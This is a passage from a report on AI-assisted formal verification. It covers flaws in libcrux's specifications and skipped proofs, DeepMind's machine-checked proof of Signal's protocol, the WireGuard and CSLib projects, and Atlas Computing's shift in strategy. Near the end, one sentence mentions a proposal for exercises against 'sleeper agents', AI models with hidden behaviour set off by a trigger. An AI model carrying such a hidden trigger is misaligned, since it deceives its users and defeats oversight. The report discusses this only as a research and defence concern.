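Cryspen replied a week later. In passages that Symbolic Software quotes (under the name "CE Labs"), Cryspen traced one fault to fallback code for a processor-specific operation and another to an "unverified wrapper" around verified code. It wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far, and that it would be very interested to hear of any. The distinction was fair, since a proof establishes nothing about code it doesn't cover. But Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen had not mentioned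 the most serious faults, including the counter. It also says Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, rejected its fixes as not made in good faith, and then adopted them within four days.

Symbolic Software then examined the part of libcrux that Cryspen called verified, and reported three errors there.

The easiest to follow is a wrong constant. ML-KEM saves space by rounding numbers below 3,329 to a smaller number of bits, and later expands them again. To expand a *d*-bit number *y*, the official standard calculates 3329*y*/2^*d* and rounds it to the nearest whole number. Computers usually round division down, so programmers first add half of the divisor:

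⌊(3329*y* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*⌋.

Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(*d*−1). Someone had apparently copied the number from the opposite operation, which divides by 3,329 and where 1,664 is correct. For *d* = 1 and *y* = 1, the correct answer is (3329 + 1)/2 = 1,665, but the specification gave 2,496. For *y* = 0, it gave 832 instead of 0.

The specification disagrees with the standard on every input for *d* = 1, 4, 5 and 10. Symbolic Software writes that this is also true for *d* = 11, but there the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero.

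Another error was in the specification of encryption. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials in a transformed form because this is faster, and has to convert the result back before adding anything to it. The specification left out this conversion in one place, so it added polynomials that were in different forms. The last error was a lemma stating that a function for extracting 12-bit numbers returns only 0 or 1, when they can be as large as 4,095.

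In the first two cases, the Rust code was right and the specification was wrong. F* should therefore have rejected any proof that the two matched, but according to Symbolic Software, it never checked one. F* lets developers "admit" a module, or accept its claims without proof, much like `sorry` in Lean. Cryspen's build admitted the modules concerned, in one case by default because the proofs were slow to check. Symbolic Software found no automatic test that turned on the full check. Cryspen's status table nonetheless listed the modules as fully verified.

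The unchecked proofs were a more serious failure than the wrong constant, because trying to finish them would have revealed the problem. Symbolic Software argues that even finished proofs would only have shown the code to be correct "against the wrong mathematical definition", but the code didn't match that definition, so the proofs could not have been completed. When different people write a program and its specification from the same standard, trying to prove that the program matches the specification tests both.

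This protection doesn't cover specifications that are too weak, and it is absent in vericoding, where the AI has only the specification to work from. A model given Cryspen's formula would have written a program that turns 0 into 832, and the proof would have succeeded. Signal Shot is in a better position because people had already written Signal's Rust code for other reasons.

Symbolic Software also reports a problem with the hax translator. A summary in its *Applied Cryptography* mentions five demonstrations in which hax's F* version of a program behaves differently from the deployed Rust. Signal Shot depends on the Aeneas translator in a similar way. Despite the dispute, Cryspen said after the launch that it intended to contribute tools and expertise to Signal Shot together with the Aeneas team.

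### Why de Moura thought Signal was within reach

At a meeting on 1 April 2026 to prepare the launch, de Moura argued that the main obstacle had changed. In *Why Lean?*, de Moura (2026) wrote, "The barrier is no longer AI capability. It is platform readiness." The evidence for AI capability was the verified version of zlib. For the platform, de Moura relied on existing tools. Aeneas could translate Rust, Mathlib supplied the mathematics, and `grind` and SymM were meant to handle thousands of verification conditions quickly. De Moura warned that without SymM, verifying something as large as Signal would be "slow and painful".

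The zlib result is weaker support for Signal Shot than it seems, because the AI wrote a new Lean version of the program and could choose a form that was easy to reason about, whereas Signal Shot has to verify the Rust code as it is. The best precedent is SymCrypt, where Microsoft verifies the Rust code that its developers write for Windows and Azure. Son Ho, who created Aeneas, said of that project, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." But SymCrypt is a library of separate cryptographic operations, so its proofs give little indication of how hard it is to verify a whole messaging protocol.

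De Moura predicted that Signal Shot would be "the Liquid Tensor Experiment of Software Verification". That experiment began in 2020, when Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, challenged Lean's users to check one of his theorems. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and still had "some small lingering doubts". Johan Commelin led a team that confirmed it with only minor corrections. Lean kept track of what remained to be proved, which allowed the team to simplify the argument without fully understanding it. The project persuaded many mathematicians that a proof assistant could handle current research, and de Moura hoped that Signal Shot would do the same for software.

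The comparison describes the teamwork well but the goal less well. Volunteers could take on separate pieces of Scholze's theorem without understanding the rest, and they could do the same with Signal's functions. But Scholze had stated one fixed theorem in advance, and he could judge whether the Lean version meant what he intended. Signal Shot has to decide on hundreds of statements before anyone can prove them, and Signal's developers keep changing the code.

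### Progress since April, and Google DeepMind's proof

In a talk on 4 June, six weeks after the launch, the Lean team still described Signal Shot as a "public moonshot" and did not say how many functions were finished. The project has attracted companies as well as volunteers. Runtime Verification, which has translated other cryptographic Rust libraries into Lean, plans to take part. Its *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes BAIF's programme as funding the proof work.

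The largest advance came from Google DeepMind. On 10 November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that the company's agents had proved the main security properties of Signal's one-to-one messaging. The technical paper has nine authors, all at Google or Google DeepMind. One of them, Samuel Schlesinger, was also on the list of collaborators that BAIF presented in April.

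DeepMind's agents worked with compiled machine code instead of translating the Rust into Lean. The team compiled version 0.105.4 of Signal's library, libsignal, together with the spqr library, for 64-bit ARM processors running Linux. It then proved theorems about the machine code, using a Lean description of what each processor instruction does. People have to trust that description, but not Aeneas or the Rust compiler, because any mistake the compiler made would be in the machine code that the theorems are about.

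The work took four weeks. Researchers and several AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote the proofs, audited the result, and flagged about 1% of the code for human re-review. The agents proved ten main theorems, according to VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026). These include forward secrecy and post-compromise security for PQXDH combined with the Triple Ratchet. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the proofs as the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. For the cases they cover, the proofs achieve what Signal Shot had planned for stage 2.

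A commenter on *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) asked who would read six million lines of Lean, noting that a paperback has about 10,000 lines. By that measure, the proof would fill 650 paperbacks, but people have to read only the 26,000 trusted lines, which would fill between two and three. That is a lot of careful reading, but an expert team can do it.

DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined. To test whether its specifications could detect bugs, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into copies of the program. In both cases, the agents proved that the altered program violated a security theorem. This is a useful check because a specification that every program satisfies would have missed both bugs. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the team knew about both beforehand.

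The proof also covers less than the headlines suggested. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the machine code came from a small command-line program linked with libsignal. The results apply to the Android and iPhone apps only if those apps run the protocol code unchanged. The team left out group chats, key generation, the use of one account on several devices, and side channels such as timing. It also assumed the underlying cryptographic methods are sound. The computational proofs cover only attackers without a quantum computer. The team proved that the handshake stays secret against a future attacker who has one, but only in the symbolic model.

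EconoTimes reports that Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, is now more confident that the code protects users' privacy. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told *Wired* that there was "a long distance to go" before the approach could cover all the world's software. Google says the approach needs a great deal of computing power.

Signal Shot still has work to do. Its plan includes session management and the credentials Signal uses for private groups, and DeepMind covered neither groups nor multiple devices. Proofs about the Rust source might also be easier to maintain than proofs about machine code, because a small edit to the source can change the machine code in many places. Signal's developers already repair their F* proofs as part of their normal work. But agents that can write the whole proof in four weeks may also be able to repair it quickly. DeepMind has published its specifications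 and proofs, so Signal Shot's contributors could use them instead of starting again.

### High Voltage and the WireGuard handshake

High Voltage has a much narrower target, the WireGuard handshake in the Linux kernel, which establishes keys when two computers connect. Commercial VPNs, private 5G networks and industrial control systems all use WireGuard. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology conceived and funded the project, and the verification company Galois is trying to verify the handshake with Math, Inc., which builds AI for formal mathematics. The goal, according to Galois' *High Voltage*, is to cut such verification work from person-years to days or weeks.

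The 1,200 lines are in C, which makes them harder to verify than the same amount of Rust. A C program can write past the end of an array or use memory it has already freed, and the compiler won't stop it. Safe Rust rules out most such errors, but with C, Galois and Math, Inc. have to prove that the code is memory-safe and that it follows the protocol. They also can't use Aeneas, which translates only Rust.

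The companies are attempting the same task with different tools. Galois is using the Verified Software Toolchain, an established system for proving C programs correct in the proof assistant Rocq. Math, Inc. is working in Lean, where tools for C are less mature, and expects to improve them along the way. If only the Rocq attempt succeeds, that will suggest that Lean's tools for C need more work, but the companies' different staff and AI systems could also explain the result.

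Galois would accept either a machine-checked proof that the handshake code is memory safe and follows its protocol specification, or a detailed account of where the tools or the AI fell short. Galois calls this "win-win", which also means that the project can hardly fail by its own standards. The account would be useful only if it were specific enough to act on. A list of the lemmas that the AI couldn't prove, with the reasons, would help other researchers much more than a general finding that AI isn't ready.

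The work could also end with a finished proof of a specification that contains a mistake, a possibility Galois doesn't list. The two-track design could reduce this risk, but only if the companies write their specifications separately and then compare them. Any difference would point to an error or an ambiguity, as the mismatch in libcrux would have done if anyone had run the check.

Galois reports no results in its description of the project and sets no deadline. A success would also be less surprising since November, when DeepMind showed that AI agents can verify the code of a widely used protocol. High Voltage could still show whether a small team can do this for C code inside an operating system, and how much it costs. Those answers would also matter to Signal Shot, which lists people from Galois and RAND as collaborators.

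## Atlas Computing: from specification tools to founding other organizations

Human experts reviewed every specification before Google DeepMind's agents proved anything about Signal. Atlas Computing set out in 2023 to build AI tools for this kind of review. By February 2026 it had announced no finished tool and was recruiting people to start organizations that would tackle other AI risks.

Evan Miyazono founded Atlas in October 2023 after leading research at Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralized internet software. His projects there included the Open Agency Architecture proposal, according to *Evan Miyazono*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that later funded the specification tool. That proposal grew into Safeguarded AI, an ARIA research programme under David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Atlas took no money from ARIA but hoped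 to make the programme's results easier to adopt. It planned to build tools with existing AI models and find out what users needed while ARIA's researchers worked on the foundations.

### Reviewing one specification instead of every output

In *Announcing Atlas Computing* (2024), Miyazono wrote that Atlas would advance "asymmetrically risk-reducing" AI capabilities, which help prevent harm more than they help cause it. An AI that finds security flaws does not qualify, because attackers can use it too and may benefit first, since patches take time to install. A proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind mainly helps the people who run it.

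Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, a two-page summary for policymakers, uses the DARPA project HACMS as its main example. HACMS researchers put verified software on an autonomous aircraft, which stayed secure while a hired team with physical access attacked it. The summary also cites an estimate that verified code in one project cost about twice as much as ordinary code. Atlas expected AI to remove most of that extra cost.

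The theory of change also depended on reducing how much AI output people had to review. People who use a chatbot have to check each answer themselves. Atlas wanted them to write a specification instead, with help from AI, and to examine it with conventional software rather than AI. A separate AI system would then produce candidate solutions, each with evidence that it met the specification, and a program would check the evidence. People would have to review only the specification, however many candidates the AI produced.

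The work this saves varies by project. In DeepMind's work on Signal, people have to trust about one line for every 250 lines of proof, whereas in Milnes's verified textbook, people have to review about a third of the lines.

The argument about asymmetry has held up less well. Atlas wanted to direct research away from language models and towards systems designed to produce verified output. Its forecast for verification was good. *Safety by Shared Synthesis* (Lin, 2024) presented a joint report with Atlas predicting that AI could make verification widespread "in years not decades". But general-purpose language models turned out to be very good at writing proofs. They are also good at finding flaws, as GPT-5.6 showed with Lean's kernel. Verified software may still favor defenders once they install it, but the AI that writes the proofs is useful to attackers too.

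### The plans for 2024

Atlas started in two fields, software and biochemistry. For biochemistry, *Announcing Atlas Computing* proposed a contest to predict toxicity, modeled on CASP, in which research teams predict the shapes of proteins. It was meant to show that people could write useful specifications for physical things, in this case a list of limits on a molecule's biological effects. This was more modest than the manifesto's demand for provably safe biochemistry, since a good forecast provides evidence rather than proof. Dickson's objection that nobody can simulate a human body would therefore have mattered less.

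Miyazono writes to supporters roughly every quarter. The February 2024 letter, *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2024), listed four main goals for the year. In the April letter, which has the same title (Miyazono, 2024), Miyazono also promised "shovel-ready" projects that could turn research into tools. Atlas planned to identify them with the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group where Shaowei Lin worked.

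| Goal | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| List of projects ready to start | May 2024 | Report with Topos, released in July |
| 200-person conference on AI with provable safety properties | 2024 | Small workshop in December 2024; a conference, FMxAI, in autumn 2025 |
| Persuade a government official to expand training in AI and verification | 2024 | None mentioned in the letters from March 2025 to February 2026 |
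| Persuade NIST, the US standards agency, to add provable safety to its approaches | 2024 | None mentioned in the same letters |
| Find money and a leader for the toxicity contest | 2024 | None mentioned in the same letters |

All of these goals except the report depended heavily on other people's decisions, and Atlas had only two staff when it launched. Miyazono had found individuals at DARPA, the National Security Agency and Amazon Web Services who supported using AI for verification. They thought the main obstacle was a shortage of trained people, which a small nonprofit could do little about in a year.

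The report was more useful. According to Miyazono's July letter (*Atlas Computing updates*, 2024), Atlas hired Topos again after its release so that Lin and Daniel Windham, Atlas's software lead, could build some of the tools the report described.

### A tool for writing and checking specifications

Atlas's two-page summary describes four kinds of tool. One would write specifications from ordinary language, and another would help people understand, compare and improve them. A third would write programs from the specifications, and a fourth would prove that the programs meet them. BAIF and the AI companies have since concentrated on programs and proofs, while Atlas chose to work on specifications. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), a Microsoft Research paper, points out that no algorithm can guarantee that a specification is correct.

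Atlas's first prototype was to be InterAgent. Miyazono (2024) wrote in *Q4 kickoff update* that Atlas would use it to test whether software developers could easily write and debug specifications with AI. It would begin with Rust code that Aeneas had translated into languages such as Lean.

By early 2025, Atlas had a grant from Schmidt Sciences and a somewhat different plan. *Atlas Computing updates* (Miyazono, 2025) describes a new tool that would formalize descriptions of cryptography written in ordinary language. If an AI model derives a specification from a program, it may copy the program's bugs into the specification, and the proof will succeed anyway. Deriving the specification from a published standard avoids this problem. Miyazono also hoped to try the method on policies unrelated to software.

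In his next letter, in April (*Atlas Computing updates*, 2025), Miyazono called the tool the "Specification IDE", after the integrated development environments in which programmers write and test code. Atlas had also agreed with BAIF that Atlas would generate specifications and check that they were correct, while BAIF would verify that code met them.

The team changed almost immediately. Atlas had hired Jason Gross, a verification researcher, for the ten months of the grant, but by mid-April Gross had left to pursue what Miyazono called "moonshot autoformalization projects". Gross later founded the company Theorem. Miyazono's two letters from this period do not describe any of Gross's experiments at Atlas, so it is unclear how much of Theorem's work began there. Lin and Alexandre Rademaker joined the project part-time.

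### From a sentence in a standard to a formal statement

Schmidt Sciences says the tool is for generating, reviewing and validating specifications. A rule for making secret keys on Curve25519 can illustrate how software might do all three.

RFC 7748, which defines key exchange on this curve, explains how to turn 32 random bytes into a secret number. The program sets the three lowest bits of the first byte and the highest bit of the last byte to 0. It sets the second-highest bit of the last byte to 1, then reads the bytes as a whole number in little-endian order.

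**Generating the statement.** An AI model first has to settle what each term means. The bytes have numbers from 0 to 31, so the last one is byte 31. Little-endian order means that byte 0 counts once, byte 1 counts 256 times, byte 2 counts 256² times, and so on. In Lean, the rule could then look roughly like this:

```
def secretNumber (b : Vector UInt8 32) : Nat :=
  littleEndian ((b.set 0 (b[0] &&& 248)).set 31 ((b[31] &&& 127) ||| 64))
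```

In binary, 248 is 11111000, so `&&& 248` clears the three lowest bits of byte 0. `&&& 127` clears the highest bit of byte 31, and `||| 64` sets the second-highest. The tool could highlight each phrase in the standard next to the code that came from it, so a reviewer could see if the model had skipped a phrase.

Many cryptographers can't read Lean, but they can check a specification by running it on examples. Here, the function returns 2^254 if all 32 bytes are 0, and 2^255 − 8 if all the bits are 1. Galois already offers a language, Cryptol, for writing and testing specifications that run like programs. Even one example can reveal a serious mistake. Cryspen's faulty formula for ML-KEM turned 0 into 832, and anyone who had compared that result with the standard would have noticed the error.

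**Comparing readings.** Suppose the model had got the byte order wrong and treated the *first* byte as the most significant. The code would look almost the same, but 32 zero bytes would give 64 instead of 2^254. A tool could use the model to generate several readings of the sentence, then search for an input that gives different answers under two of them. The reviewer would see both answers and choose the right one, which is much easier than deciding whether a formula is correct.

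**Checking it against the rest of the document.** RFC 7748 also describes the result. The secret number is always 2^254 plus eight times a number between 0 and 2^251 − 1. The tool can formalize this sentence separately and try to prove that it follows from the first:

```
theorem secretNumber_form (b : Vector UInt8 32) :
    ∃ k < 2^251, secretNumber b = 2^254 + 8 * k
```

The proof depends on counting bits. The rule fixes bits 0, 1, 2 and 255 at 0 and bit 254 at 1, leaving the 251 bits from 3 to 253 unchanged, which give *k* in binary. With the wrong byte order the theorem is false, because 64 is far smaller than 2^254. The reviewer would see from the failed proof that the model had misread one of the two sentences.

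**Looking for gaps.** A model might instead have used the second sentence as the whole specification. A function that returned 2^254 for every input would satisfy it, and everybody would have the same secret key. To expose this, the tool could use a solver to find two different outputs that the specification allows for the same input, such as 2^254 and 2^254 + 8. The first sentence doesn't have this problem, because it determines exactly one output for each input.

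A person still has to interpret such a warning, because a specification may allow several outputs on purpose, as BAIF's theorem about reducing large numbers does. The tool also couldn't check whether the standard itself is good.

Cryptography is a good place to start because its standards are precise and often come with worked examples. A hospital's privacy policy or a company's rules for its AI agents would be harder. Two readings of a policy might give different answers for a case its writers never considered, and the writers might not agree on the right one. The tool would still help find such cases, but people would then have to change the policy itself, not just its formal version.

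### What Atlas released

Atlas shared its plans for the tool fairly openly. Miyazono's letters link to part of the grant proposal, a set of four slides, and monthly reports for Schmidt Sciences. Miyazono also invited readers to follow Atlas on GitHub for demonstrations.

Atlas Computing's *Verus Merge Sort Specification*, a small example on GitHub, turns ordinary comments in a Rust sorting program into a specification for Verus. After 15 to 20 rounds of corrections, the finished file passes with "7 verified, 0 errors". Atlas doesn't say whether the Schmidt grant paid for this example.

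One comment in the original program required the value at position *i* to be smaller than the value at position *j* whenever *i* comes before *j*. Taken literally, this makes it impossible to sort a list that contains the same number twice. The formal version also allows the two values to be equal, which is surely what the programmer meant. This is an improvement, but the project's notes describe it as a direct translation. A tool for reviewing specifications should report such a change so that a person can approve it.

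Another comment required the output to have the same values as the input in a different order. The specification expresses this with a function called `same_multiset_i32`, but the function is only marked as unimplemented, so Verus has no definition of the condition. The program also uses `admit` to skip the proofs that this condition holds and that merging two sorted lists gives a sorted list. With these assumptions, Verus would also accept a merge function that returned the right number of zeros.

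Verus did confirm that the program always finishes, never reads outside a list and never overflows. The notes disclose the assumptions and explain what it would take to remove them. But they also call the result "fully verified" and state that the specification precisely captures the informal intent, which can't be true while one of its conditions has no meaning. The example is a reasonable demonstration of turning comments into formal language, and it also shows why people need help checking the result.

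In the three letters after April 2025, Miyazono didn't mention the Specification IDE by name or announce its release. Other groups developed parts of what Atlas had described. Swamy and Lahiri had agents test specifications on small examples, and Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy. DeepMind used several AI models to help write Signal's specifications. Atlas identified an important problem early, but most of the published progress on it came from larger teams.

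### Workshops and FMxAI

Atlas achieved more as an organizer. In December 2024 it helped run a workshop in Berkeley on using AI to produce proofs at scale. In March 2025 it brought together about 40 researchers, funders and people from industry for a Guaranteed Safe AI Summit. Miyazono reported "a few small wins" from the summit and hoped a large collaboration would follow.

Atlas had also planned a workshop in Ottawa that May, alongside a major software engineering conference, but postponed it to organize a bigger meeting, FMxAI 2025, for people who work on both formal methods and AI. Miyazono (2025) wrote in the November *Atlas Computing updates* that 70% of survey respondents would attend another event and highly recommend it to colleagues. Miyazono didn't give the number of participants or replies, so the figure doesn't show whether FMxAI reached the 200 people Atlas had wanted in 2024.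 People who enjoyed a meeting are also more likely to answer a survey about it.

The benefit of such meetings is hard to measure, but this field particularly needs them because formal methods researchers often know little about training AI models, and many AI researchers know little about writing specifications. Atlas prepared another FMxAI event for June 2026. *Atlas Computing*, the organization's public accounts page on Open Collective, includes a separate project for the participants' expenses.

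### Tamper-resistant AI hardware and Earendil

Atlas's other technical project was the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which is hardware that could enforce rules about how people use AI chips. A small "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip and monitor what it does. A protective enclosure would surround both to stop the owner from tampering with them.

If two countries agreed to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a single model, each would want to know that the other was complying without having to reveal its own models or data. The guarantee processor could track the computation and enforce the limit without disclosing what the chip was working on. The design would be open source so that both sides could inspect it, and they could update the rules later.

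This is close to the secure hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, and it needs verification for the same reason. A bug in the guarantee processor's software might let an owner avoid every rule, so a proof that the software enforces them would be valuable. But the proof wouldn't address Dickson's objection about faulty or altered chips, or show that the enclosure could resist a well-equipped government.

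In early 2025 Atlas spun the project out as a company, Earendil LLC, with Miyazono as a senior adviser. Earendil planned to write technical designs and "cleanroom recipes" (manufacturing instructions) for the physical security layers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme concerned with risks from advanced technology, had offered money specifically for flexHEGs, so a separate organization could pursue the work without competing for Atlas's general funds.

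Earendil and Theorem both grew out of Atlas within a few months. Atlas can take only limited credit for Theorem, since Gross had been there only briefly and already had the necessary expertise. Still, by spring 2025 Atlas had arguably done more to launch other organizations than to build its own tools.

### The new strategy

Miyazono announced the change in a letter from Atlas Computing in August 2025. Atlas would help specialists start work on the "most important, neglected problems" that powerful AI creates. It would publish lists of problems, possible solutions and the skills each one needed. A solution might be a company, a nonprofit, a government policy or a project inside an AI laboratory.

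This change was partly in line with Atlas's earlier plans. *Announcing Atlas Computing* had proposed turning the verification and toxicity projects into start-ups or focused research organizations once they had made significant progress, and then moving on to other risks, but Atlas began the later stage without finishing the first.

Miyazono's main reason was scale. Miyazono, who had become a research fellow at Convergent Research, thought the work on formal verification and hardware made more sense "at the scale of" an FRO. Open Collective records about $2.1 million in donations to Atlas over its whole existence, whereas Convergent envisioned budgets of $20–50 million for its first FROs. A useful specification tool would need an editor, a solver, large libraries of definitions and experts in each subject, which a few part-time staff would struggle to provide.

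Miyazono wrote that much of this work would continue "with my Convergent Research hat". An FRO for specifications would fill a gap, because the Lean FRO maintains the language and BAIF concentrates on proofs about code. In April, Miyazono had been preparing proposals for large verification projects, including contributions to Convergent's list of research bottlenecks. But in letters up to February 2026, Miyazono doesn't name a leader, a budget or a starting date for such an FRO. Until it has them, the plan to build better specification tools depends on other organizations.

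With the verification projects moving to Convergent, Atlas needed another purpose, and it chose founding other organizations. Miyazono (2026) gave a further reason for this choice in the February *Atlas Computing updates*: many grantmakers complained that they couldn't find organizations with the knowledge, contacts and skills to solve the most important problems. Atlas would therefore start with the problem, design a solution, and only then look for someone to lead it, whereas most incubators begin with a promising founder and help that person develop an idea.

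The grantmakers' complaint is plausible, but Atlas had a reason to agree with them because it was asking such grantmakers for money. The test of the complaint will be whether grantmakers fund the organizations Atlas designs.

Miyazono's interests had broadened too. The Institute for Progress' *Evan Miyazono* page lists a proposal, dated 11 August 2025, for the US Department of Defense to lead exercises against "sleeper agents", AI models with hidden behavior that a particular signal triggers. Formal verification can do little against sleeper agents, because nobody knows how to write a specification that a large neural network provably meets.

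### Field strategists and founders

Atlas's job advertisements show how much its work has changed. *Formal Verification and AI Research Lead*, which Atlas Computing published under its old strategy, describes a role using machine learning to speed up verification and helping turn the results into a useful tool within a year. Atlas now wants two other kinds of staff.

Atlas Computing's *Field Strategist* describes a plan to hire three to seven field strategists, who work on several problems at once. In the first six months, each should write at least two plans for dealing with specific risks. Every plan needs experts who will confirm that the solution is plausible and decision-makers who will confirm that it would change what they do. The strategist should also find a possible leader for one of the new organizations and introduce that person to funders.

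Atlas Computing's *Incubated Founder* offers founders six months to two years to develop a plan, recruit a team and win a first grant of around $10 million. Each founder commits to a single problem, and the first group will work on securing AI infrastructure. Possible projects include preventing the theft of AI models, detecting whether someone has tampered with their training data, and proving to outsiders what a data center is doing. Atlas wants people with long experience in security, because it thinks most people who work on catastrophic AI risk lack it.

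Requiring decision-makers to commit in advance is sensible, and it might have helped Atlas's own early projects. For example, cryptographers who had promised to use the Specification IDE could have told the team what to finish first. But these six-month targets count documents and introductions, while a new organization reduces risk only if it later solves its problem, which may take years.

Recruitment has been slower than Miyazono hoped. In November 2025, Miyazono expected a small group of staff to start in December or January. By February 2026, the expected start had moved to later that quarter, and Atlas was still raising money and showing funders a draft budget. In November 2026, a job site still carried *Field Strategist*, Convergent Research's advertisement for the same position at Atlas. Such sites often leave old advertisements online, so Atlas may have filled some of the posts by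 then. This version of the advertisement replaces biosecurity with data center security among the likely subjects for the first group, in line with the plan for founders.

Formal verification of software appears in neither the founders' list of projects nor the strategists' list of useful experience. Atlas stayed connected to the field through Rademaker, who was also technical lead of CSLib, a shared Lean library for computer science. In the February letter, Miyazono reported that Rademaker had launched CSLib's website and a project to formalize Amazon's code for arithmetic on very large numbers.

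## CSLib, a shared library for verifying programs in Lean

CSLib, which Rademaker helps lead, is meant to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. By June 2026, according to the Lean team's talk, Mathlib had more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors. Someone proving a fact about prime numbers can start from definitions that hundreds of people already use, but proving a fact about a program often requires first defining what each instruction does and what counts as a run.

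Teams therefore repeat each other's work. Google DeepMind's proof about Signal depends on a Lean description of Arm processors, and a project to verify Amazon's cryptographic arithmetic (discussed below) is writing its own. To combine theorems based on two such descriptions, someone must first prove that the descriptions agree.

The white paper *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) divides the project into two "pillars". One is a library of formalized theory, covering algorithms, models of computation and programming languages. The other is a set of tools for proving properties of ordinary code. Clark Barrett, who works at Stanford and Amazon, announced the project in July 2025, and it officially launched in February 2026.

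### Defining a program's run once

Henson and Montesi (2026), in *Computer Science as Infrastructure*, describe the definitions at the center of the library. The main one is the labelled transition system, which in simplified form is:

```
structure LTS (State Label : Type) where
  Tr : State → Label → State → Prop
```

`Tr s a t` means that the system can go from state *s* to state *t* in one step while doing *a*. For a program, a state could be the contents of its memory, and the label *a* could be a message it sends. A run is a chain of such steps. Anyone who defines the single steps of a new language can use CSLib's definitions of runs and reachable states, and its theorems about them.

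CSLib also defines several ways in which two systems can be equivalent. For example, one vending machine might take a coin and then let the customer choose tea or coffee, while another picks the drink at random as soon as the coin goes in. Both can produce the same sequences of events, coin then tea or coin then coffee, so they are "trace equivalent", even though only the first always lets the customer have tea.

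Bisimilarity is a stricter test. Each machine must be able to match every step of the other, and the states they reach must match in the same way. These machines fail because, once the second can only serve tea, it can't match the first machine's option of serving coffee. The library contains a proof that bisimilar systems are always trace equivalent, but that trace equivalent systems are not always bisimilar. For CCS, a small language for describing programs that run at the same time, it also has a proof that replacing one part of a system with a bisimilar part leaves the whole system bisimilar to the original. Engineers need such results to replace a component without verifying everything again.

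Henson and Montesi chose many of the definitions so that `grind` could do the routine proofs. When `grind` keeps failing on a concept, they take that as a sign the definition needs work. Their formalization of System F, a theoretical programming language, is about 45% shorter than the Rocq version they modeled it on.

Proofs about algorithms also need a way to count steps. The white paper proposes a simple method in which a function returns its answer with a running total, and the programmer marks each operation that adds to the total. Its example is merge sort, which splits a list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. One theorem states that the output is a sorted permutation of the input, and another that sorting *n* items takes at most *n*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ comparisons, or 24 for a list of eight.

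Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer could put the marks in the wrong places. With no marks at all, the total would always be 0 and the theorem about speed would still be true. The method also can't show that no algorithm solves a problem faster than some limit, so they plan to add more detailed models of computers later.

### From a loop to a Lean proof

The tools for ordinary code are built around Boole, an intermediate language that looks like textbook pseudocode. With an intermediate language, developers can write one generator of verification conditions and use it for several programming languages. Dafny already works in a similar way, translating programs into a language called Boogie.

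The white paper demonstrates Boole with a loop that adds up whole numbers. With different names and simpler notation, it looks like this:

```
procedure addUp (n)
  requires n ≥ 0
  total := 0
  k := 0
  while k < n
    invariant k ≤ n and total = k * (k - 1) / 2
    total := total + k
    k := k + 1
  assert total = n * (n - 1) / 2
  assert k = n
```

The tool turns this into four verification conditions, each an ordinary Lean theorem. One is that the invariant holds before the first pass, when *k* and *total* are both 0. Another is that each pass preserves it. If *total* = *k*(*k* − 1)/2 before the pass, then afterwards *total* is

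*k*(*k* − 1)/2 + *k* = (*k* + 1)*k*/2,

which is the same formula with *k* + 1 in place of *k*. The other two conditions are the assertions at the end. The loop stops when *k* is no longer less than *n*, and the invariant says that *k* is at most *n*, so *k* = *n*. Substituting *n* for *k* in the formula gives the required total. If the programmer had left *k* ≤ *n* out of the invariant, the tool would know only that *k* is at least *n*, and neither assertion would follow.

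A tactic called `smt` proves all four. Barrett (2026) describes the tactic in *CSLib*, a conference talk in May. `smt` translates the Lean goal into a formula for the automatic solver cvc5. If cvc5 finds a proof, the tactic rebuilds it step by step in Lean for the kernel to check, so nobody has to trust cvc5.

The example also contains a small mistake that no solver would catch. The white paper's caption says the program computes the sum of the first *n* positive integers, but it adds the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1. For *n* = 3, the result is 3 instead of 6. The proof still succeeds because the assertions match the code, not the caption.

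Harder conditions may need a person or an AI model. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) gives an example in which Velvet, the Dafny-style verifier in Lean, generates 15 verification conditions for a program that decides whether a number is *not* prime. Lean's automation proves 14, and the user can prove the last one by hand or give it to an AI prover such as Aristotle. Velvet's developers have proved in Lean that the conditions imply that the program is correct. Barrett and colleagues describe Boole's generator as a prototype and report no such proof for it.

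In the first half of 2026, the stages of the pipeline were at very different points:

| Stage | Status |
|---|---|
| Translate Rust, Python or C code into Boole | Planned |
| Write programs directly in Boole | Early version available; pointers and concurrency still to come |
| Generate verification conditions in Lean | Prototype, shown on small programs |
| Prove the conditions | `smt`, `grind` and AI provers available |
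| Library of verified Boole programs | Planned for the end of 2026 |

Without the translations, anyone with an existing program has to rewrite it in Boole by hand, and the proof then applies to the rewritten version. Aeneas already offers another way to verify Rust programs, and BAIF and Microsoft both use it. But Aeneas relies on Rust's rules about when code may change data, which C and Python don't have. Boole could therefore be most useful for C and Python, although its early version doesn't support pointers, which most C programs use.

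On one slide, Barrett calls the translations "trusted", which would mean that a bug in a translator could make a proof worthless. Another slide shows verified translation, where the translations come with proofs and users would have to trust only Lean's kernel and the formal description of the programming language. That would be much better but more work, because someone would have to describe all of Python or C precisely.

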